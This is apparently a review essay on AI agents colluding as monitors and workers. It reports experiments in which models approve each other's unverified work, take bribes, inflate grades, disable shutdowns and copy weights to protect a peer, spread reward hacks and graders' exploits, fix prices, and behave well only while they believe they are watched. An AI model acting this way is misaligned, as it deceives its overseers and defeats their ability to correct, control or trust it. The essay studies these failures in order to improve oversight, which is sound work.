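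| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward seems necessary to start collusion but not to sustain it. One Gemini agent, knowing the reward had stopped, wrote that it was "torn" and then accepted anyway.

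The failure of the unexplained penalty is weaker evidence that the agents ignored incentives. If 87% of the work is correct, a 10-point penalty for each unverified acceptance gives an agent these average payoffs.

| | Other agent accepts | Other agent rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts | 7.4 | 0 |
| Agent rejects | 10 | 2.6 |

Each agent does better by rejecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both accept than if they both reject. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which partners who expect to meet again can have good reason to keep cooperating. The penalty would have to exceed 14.8 points before joint rejection gave them a higher reward than joint acceptance. The agents may not have worked any of this out, since they had only four episodes to notice the lower rewards. But the payoffs can't explain why pairs carried on after they knew the reward had stopped.

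Simple repetition doesn't explain the continued collusion either. When Cahyono changed the rule to let agents that had mostly rejected rely on a summary, almost all of them accepted immediately. The agents that kept colluding seem to have treated their earlier decisions as a precedent for what counts as enough evidence.

That precedent can persist after an agent's partner is replaced. When Cahyono replaced one agent with a new one and stopped the reward, the newcomer always rejected unverified work, but the remaining agent still accepted it in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept it too. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer ran on a different model. Rotating monitors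 makes it harder for them to trade favours, but it may therefore do little about a bad precedent that each monitor carries with it.

Wiping both memories stopped the collusion every time. Deleting only the messages, the private notes or the reasons for past verdicts failed to stop it in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted material. A company that finds lax monitors should therefore start new sessions rather than edit the old ones.

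The best remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted faulty work. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, even though there was no penalty or audit.

These results may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono continued the experiment only with pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. The agents also kept a full transcript, and agents with shorter memories might stop colluding sooner.

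Reading the agents' messages would have missed much of the collusion. Some pairs openly agreed to accept each other's work, but GPT-6-Luna pairs colluded without ever doing so. Messages can also show attempts to collude that have little effect on the outcome, which *Colosseum* (2026), a paper presenting a method for auditing groups of agents, calls "collusion-on-paper". A company can learn more by comparing verdicts with the evidence behind them than by reading messages.

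### Rewarding evidence instead of lucky guesses

Luo and colleagues show why punishing wrong approvals may not be enough. Suppose a monitor scores 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and loses an extra λ whenever it accepts faulty work. If a share p of the work is correct, a monitor with no evidence does better by accepting whenever

λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

At p = 0.87, the extra penalty has to be more than 11. In the example of the 100 coding agents, where 95 changes a day are sound, it has to be more than 36, or more than 196 if 99 were sound. Better workers therefore make it harder to deter a monitor from approving everything. Planted faults help by lowering p. If half the work a monitor sees is faulty, no extra penalty is needed.

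The alternative is to reward a verdict for the evidence behind it. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B this way. If the complete log had arrived, a right verdict scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1. Without it, rejecting scored 0 and accepting scored −1, even if the work was correct. They also rewarded each agent for solving its own tasks, because task performance fell when they left this out.

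After 192 training runs, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%, and the agents solved about as many tasks as before. In a version of the game where logs could get through, the trained model accepted 92% of the time once it had the complete log, the same as before training, so it hadn't simply learned to reject. When paired with an untrained partner, it accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% before training.

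This is some of the more direct evidence that training under an oversight mechanism can work, especially since the agents still received feedback that made rule-breaking look correct. But the tests covered only ten task sequences in one environment. The method also needs software outside the agents' control to confirm that the evidence has arrived. Software can do this for a rule such as "approve only after the tests pass", but not for a judgement about good design.

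The reward also doesn't remove the incentive to skim. When 87% of the work is correct, a monitor that accepts the work without reading the log after it arrives scores 0.74 on average, while a perfect reader scores 1. If careful reading takes more effort than the extra 0.26 is worth to the monitor, the verifier's dilemma returns.

### Paying the agent that sets the fines

In mutual verification, the principal's reward encouraged the agents to approve each other's work. *When Transparency Backfires* tests whether agents will also pay for lenient treatment. In each game, five agents play 15 rounds and each receive 10 points a round, which they can keep or put into a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 and split equally among the players. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more in a given round by contributing nothing (*free riding*). One player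 is the leader and can fine the others, which destroys the fined points.

In some games, members could also offer the leader payments with a private note. The leader could take the money and fine them anyway. GPT-5.6 Luna played every unscripted role in half of the study's 4,320 games, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in the other half.

GPT leaders fined free riders less if they offered a payment. Leaders told only to maximise their own earnings fined free riders who offered nothing 7.7 points on average, and those who offered a payment 1.8. Telling leaders to put the group's earnings first reduced the fines, but they still fined free riders who offered nothing more than those who offered a payment (2.3 points against 0.7). Members chose for themselves whether to offer a payment, so the comparison doesn't prove that the payments caused the leniency, but the same pattern appeared at every level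 of contribution.

Leniency on this scale can make free riding profitable. When the pool grows by a factor of 2.5, a member who contributes all 10 points gets 5 back, and so loses 5. A free rider who pays a fine of 7.7 loses more, but one who offers a single point and pays a fine of 1.8 loses only 2.8. Allowing payments lowered GPT groups' total earnings by 5.5% to 8.4%, depending on the leader's instructions.

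Claude members hardly ever offered payments, and their leaders gave no comparable discount to those who did. But a leader can avoid corruption and still be a poor enforcer. Claude groups lost earnings in some conditions, partly because their leaders fined too much.

The experimenters then showed every player the past contributions, offers to the leader, accepted payments and fines. They also added a scripted free rider that never contributed and offered the leader one point each round. With this free rider present, disclosure lowered GPT groups' earnings by 15.2% when the leader's instructions were purely selfish, 12.4% when they also included helping the group, and 3.5% when they put the group first. The 3.5% drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Claude groups' earnings fell by between 4.5% and 8.6%.

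A likely reason is that members could see from the records that free riding could be profitable. In the GPT groups, members' offers to leaders rose at least ninefold, although from a very low level. Claude members didn't turn to bribery, but under some leaders they contributed less after seeing someone else contribute nothing.

Without the scripted free rider, disclosure lowered earnings by 7.3% under selfish GPT leaders and raised them by 9.1% under Claude leaders that put the group first.

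In the experiment, the players who saw the leader taking payments had no power to replace or punish it, so the result doesn't show that transparency is bad for oversight in general. A company could give the same records to an auditor with that power and withhold them from the workers. The study also disclosed everything together, so it can't separate the effect of seeing bribes from the effect of seeing other members free ride.

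### Protecting another model for nothing

A monitor may protect a worker even when nobody offers the monitor anything for doing so. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports this in all eight models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Kahn (2026) describes the set-up in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. Each model played an agent at a fictional company, OpenBrain, and had to grade another model's work or manage the server that held that model's weights. If the agent did its job properly, the company would shut the other model down. The prompt never asked the agent to prevent the shutdown, but documents in the environment described the two models' past dealings.

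Some agents raised a peer's grades to keep it above the threshold for shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. Agents also sabotaged the shutdown directly. Gemini 3 Flash disabled it in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the peer, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials. These rates don't cover inflated grades, which are the greater concern for a company that relies on AI reviewers.

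Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal is inconvenient but much less dangerous than a false grade, because the company knows about it.

These results call for caution because the company was fictional and honest work led to a shutdown in every scenario, so the models may have been playing a role or following patterns from stories. The researchers list role-play as a possible explanation, along with safety training that made models too reluctant to cause harm. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) also quotes them suggesting "something resembling AI solidarity", but the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

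Prompts can also produce such behaviour. Kahn reports that in a Google DeepMind study, models' resistance to their own shutdown almost disappeared when the prompt did not stress the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, who led the research on peer-preservation, replied that her team's prompts contained no such wording. Her team also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied weights when it ran in Gemini CLI, a tool that companies use. This makes it less likely that the test software caused the behaviour, though the scenario was artificial.

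A separate experiment suggests that the behaviour isn't universal. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, tested four models and found three patterns, one of which was full compliance with the shutdown. Merely mentioning a peer raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%.

Similar models may also favour each other. In Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared more considerate towards models of their own family than towards others. Cassel and colleagues stress that considerate behaviour doesn't reveal its motive. Even so, the result is another reason to take at least some monitors from a different family. An even easier precaution would be not to tell monitors what happens to a worker after a bad grade.

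### A hundred mathematicians and no referee

Agents sometimes report cheating without any reward for doing so. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind observed this in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to Clark, they had 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents work on 71 mathematics problems, some of them unsolved. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs. Their instructions prohibited cheating and warned that the system would detect it.

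After about an hour, when the group had solved 37 problems, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. Its false proofs went into the shared library, where other agents could copy the trick, and within 27 minutes the grader had marked the other 34 problems as solved. Only 9% of the agents readily used the exploit. Another 5% used it after hesitating, and 62% never noticed what was happening.

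The remaining 24% objected. They filed bug reports, warned others, posted public complaints and proposed repairs to the grader, and one stopped work in protest. None of this stopped the cheating. The agents had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library, and nobody was monitoring the reporting channel.

The contest also put honest agents at a disadvantage. Once an agent had submitted an accepted proof, the problem disappeared from the pool, so a rival's trick could make an honest agent's work on it useless. Some of the agents that changed sides gave this as a reason. Others saw false proofs pass and concluded that the warning about detection was a bluff.

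This was a single run with one model, so we can't use the 24% to estimate how often agents will object in general. But the run suggests that a company shouldn't spend all its effort on rewards for informers, because these agents informed without being rewarded and nobody acted on their reports.

### How one cheat becomes many

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied the spread of cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming task with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fool the test and allowed the agent to stop and report the problem.

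7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when working alone, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to a one-sentence explanation in the team instructions that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, and only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

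When agents could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Fewer agents copied the cheat when it was marked as rejected, but most still did. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. The rejected code stayed in the shared record, where other agents could learn how to pass the test.

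Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the other results come from GPT-5.6 Luna alone.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. None of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, so how far cheating spreads may depend heavily on the task.

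Warnings worked much better before the system had approved a cheat. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted. A company therefore benefits from running hidden tests before it marks work as accepted, and from removing rejected work from view. Vaid didn't test removal. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so those experiments measure how cheating spreads better than how often it starts.

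### Breaking up a price cartel

Experiments on price-fixing test more directly what makes collusion fail. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had agents based on DeepSeek-R1 compete by repeatedly setting prices. Without being asked to collude, two agents with long planning horizons settled on prices 22% above the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
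|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model and one simple learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, as theory predicts. The threat of a price war is less of a deterrent to an agent that gives little weight to future profits, and an agent that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably punish a price cut. A difference in model size had almost no effect on collusion, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Pairing a strong monitor with a weaker worker from the same model family may therefore not be enough to prevent collusion.

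The effect of group size is harder to apply to oversight. Five sellers failed to keep prices high, but among copies that shared quiz answers through a wiki, larger groups colluded more. This is probably because a cartel needs every seller to take part, since any one of them can undercut it, whereas a single copy that posts an answer can help all the others. Collusion among monitors resembles the cartel if it requires all of them to stay silent, but a trick for passing a test is more like the quiz answers, because one agent can share it with the rest.

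### Telling agents that somebody is watching

Telling AI agents not to collude seems to do little if nobody enforces it. In *Position* (2026), which argues for certifying AI agents before they make market decisions, DeepSeek-R1 agents kept prices high even when their prompts told them not to collude. Another model couldn't reliably tell from the agents' written reasoning whether the experimenters had steered them towards collusion or competition. The paper acknowledges the objection that small, repeated pricing games may themselves encourage collusion, but argues that real markets often have stable competitors and predictable demand, which make collusion easier.

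Warnings work better when agents can see that a violation has consequences. In Cahyono's experiment, an audit message that named the violation cut GPT-6-Luna's collusion from 83% to 19%, while the same penalty without an explanation had no clear effect. The message had a much smaller effect on the other two models. In Vaid's experiments, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record showed that an audit had reversed an acceptance and penalised the cheat's author.

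Even a believable warning may change agents' behavior only while they think someone is watching. Some models in the peer-preservation scenarios graded accurately when they believed people were monitoring them, but inflated grades or copied weights when they believed no one was. The company would do better to make all monitoring look alike and check the grades later against known faults.

### Incentives, precedents and bad rules

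Incentives had the clearest effects in the bribery and pricing games. Leniency made free riding worthwhile, and a seller's planning horizon changed the prices it charged, much as theory predicts. Incentives also explain why the agents in the verification game began to approve each other's work, since unrewarded pairs never did. Better payoffs should help in all these cases.

Payoffs explain much less of the later behaviour. The verification agents carried on after the reward had stopped, and Vaid's agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected. These look like precedent and imitation, which a company can reduce by starting fresh sessions and controlling more tightly what agents see. A larger fine might also help, but the company's own shared records could keep reintroducing the behaviour the fine is meant to suppress.

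Much of the trouble also began with demands that agents couldn't meet honestly. The complete log was too large for the channel, correct code failed the faulty test, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tasks that nobody could solve. These experiments may therefore exaggerate the risk for a company whose rules work. But companies often write broken tests and unworkable procedures without noticing, and an agent that quietly works around one hides the fault from the people who could fix it. Claude Opus 5.5's reports of the faulty test were honest, and they also showed that the test needed fixing.

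Peer-preservation doesn't fit any of these explanations well. The agents had no promised reward and no colleague's example to copy, and they could have followed their instructions. Tirole's remedy for a corrupt supervisor is to pay the supervisor more for the truth than the worker would pay for silence. But here the worker offers no bribe, and nobody yet knows what reward, if any, would outweigh whatever leads the monitor to protect the worker.
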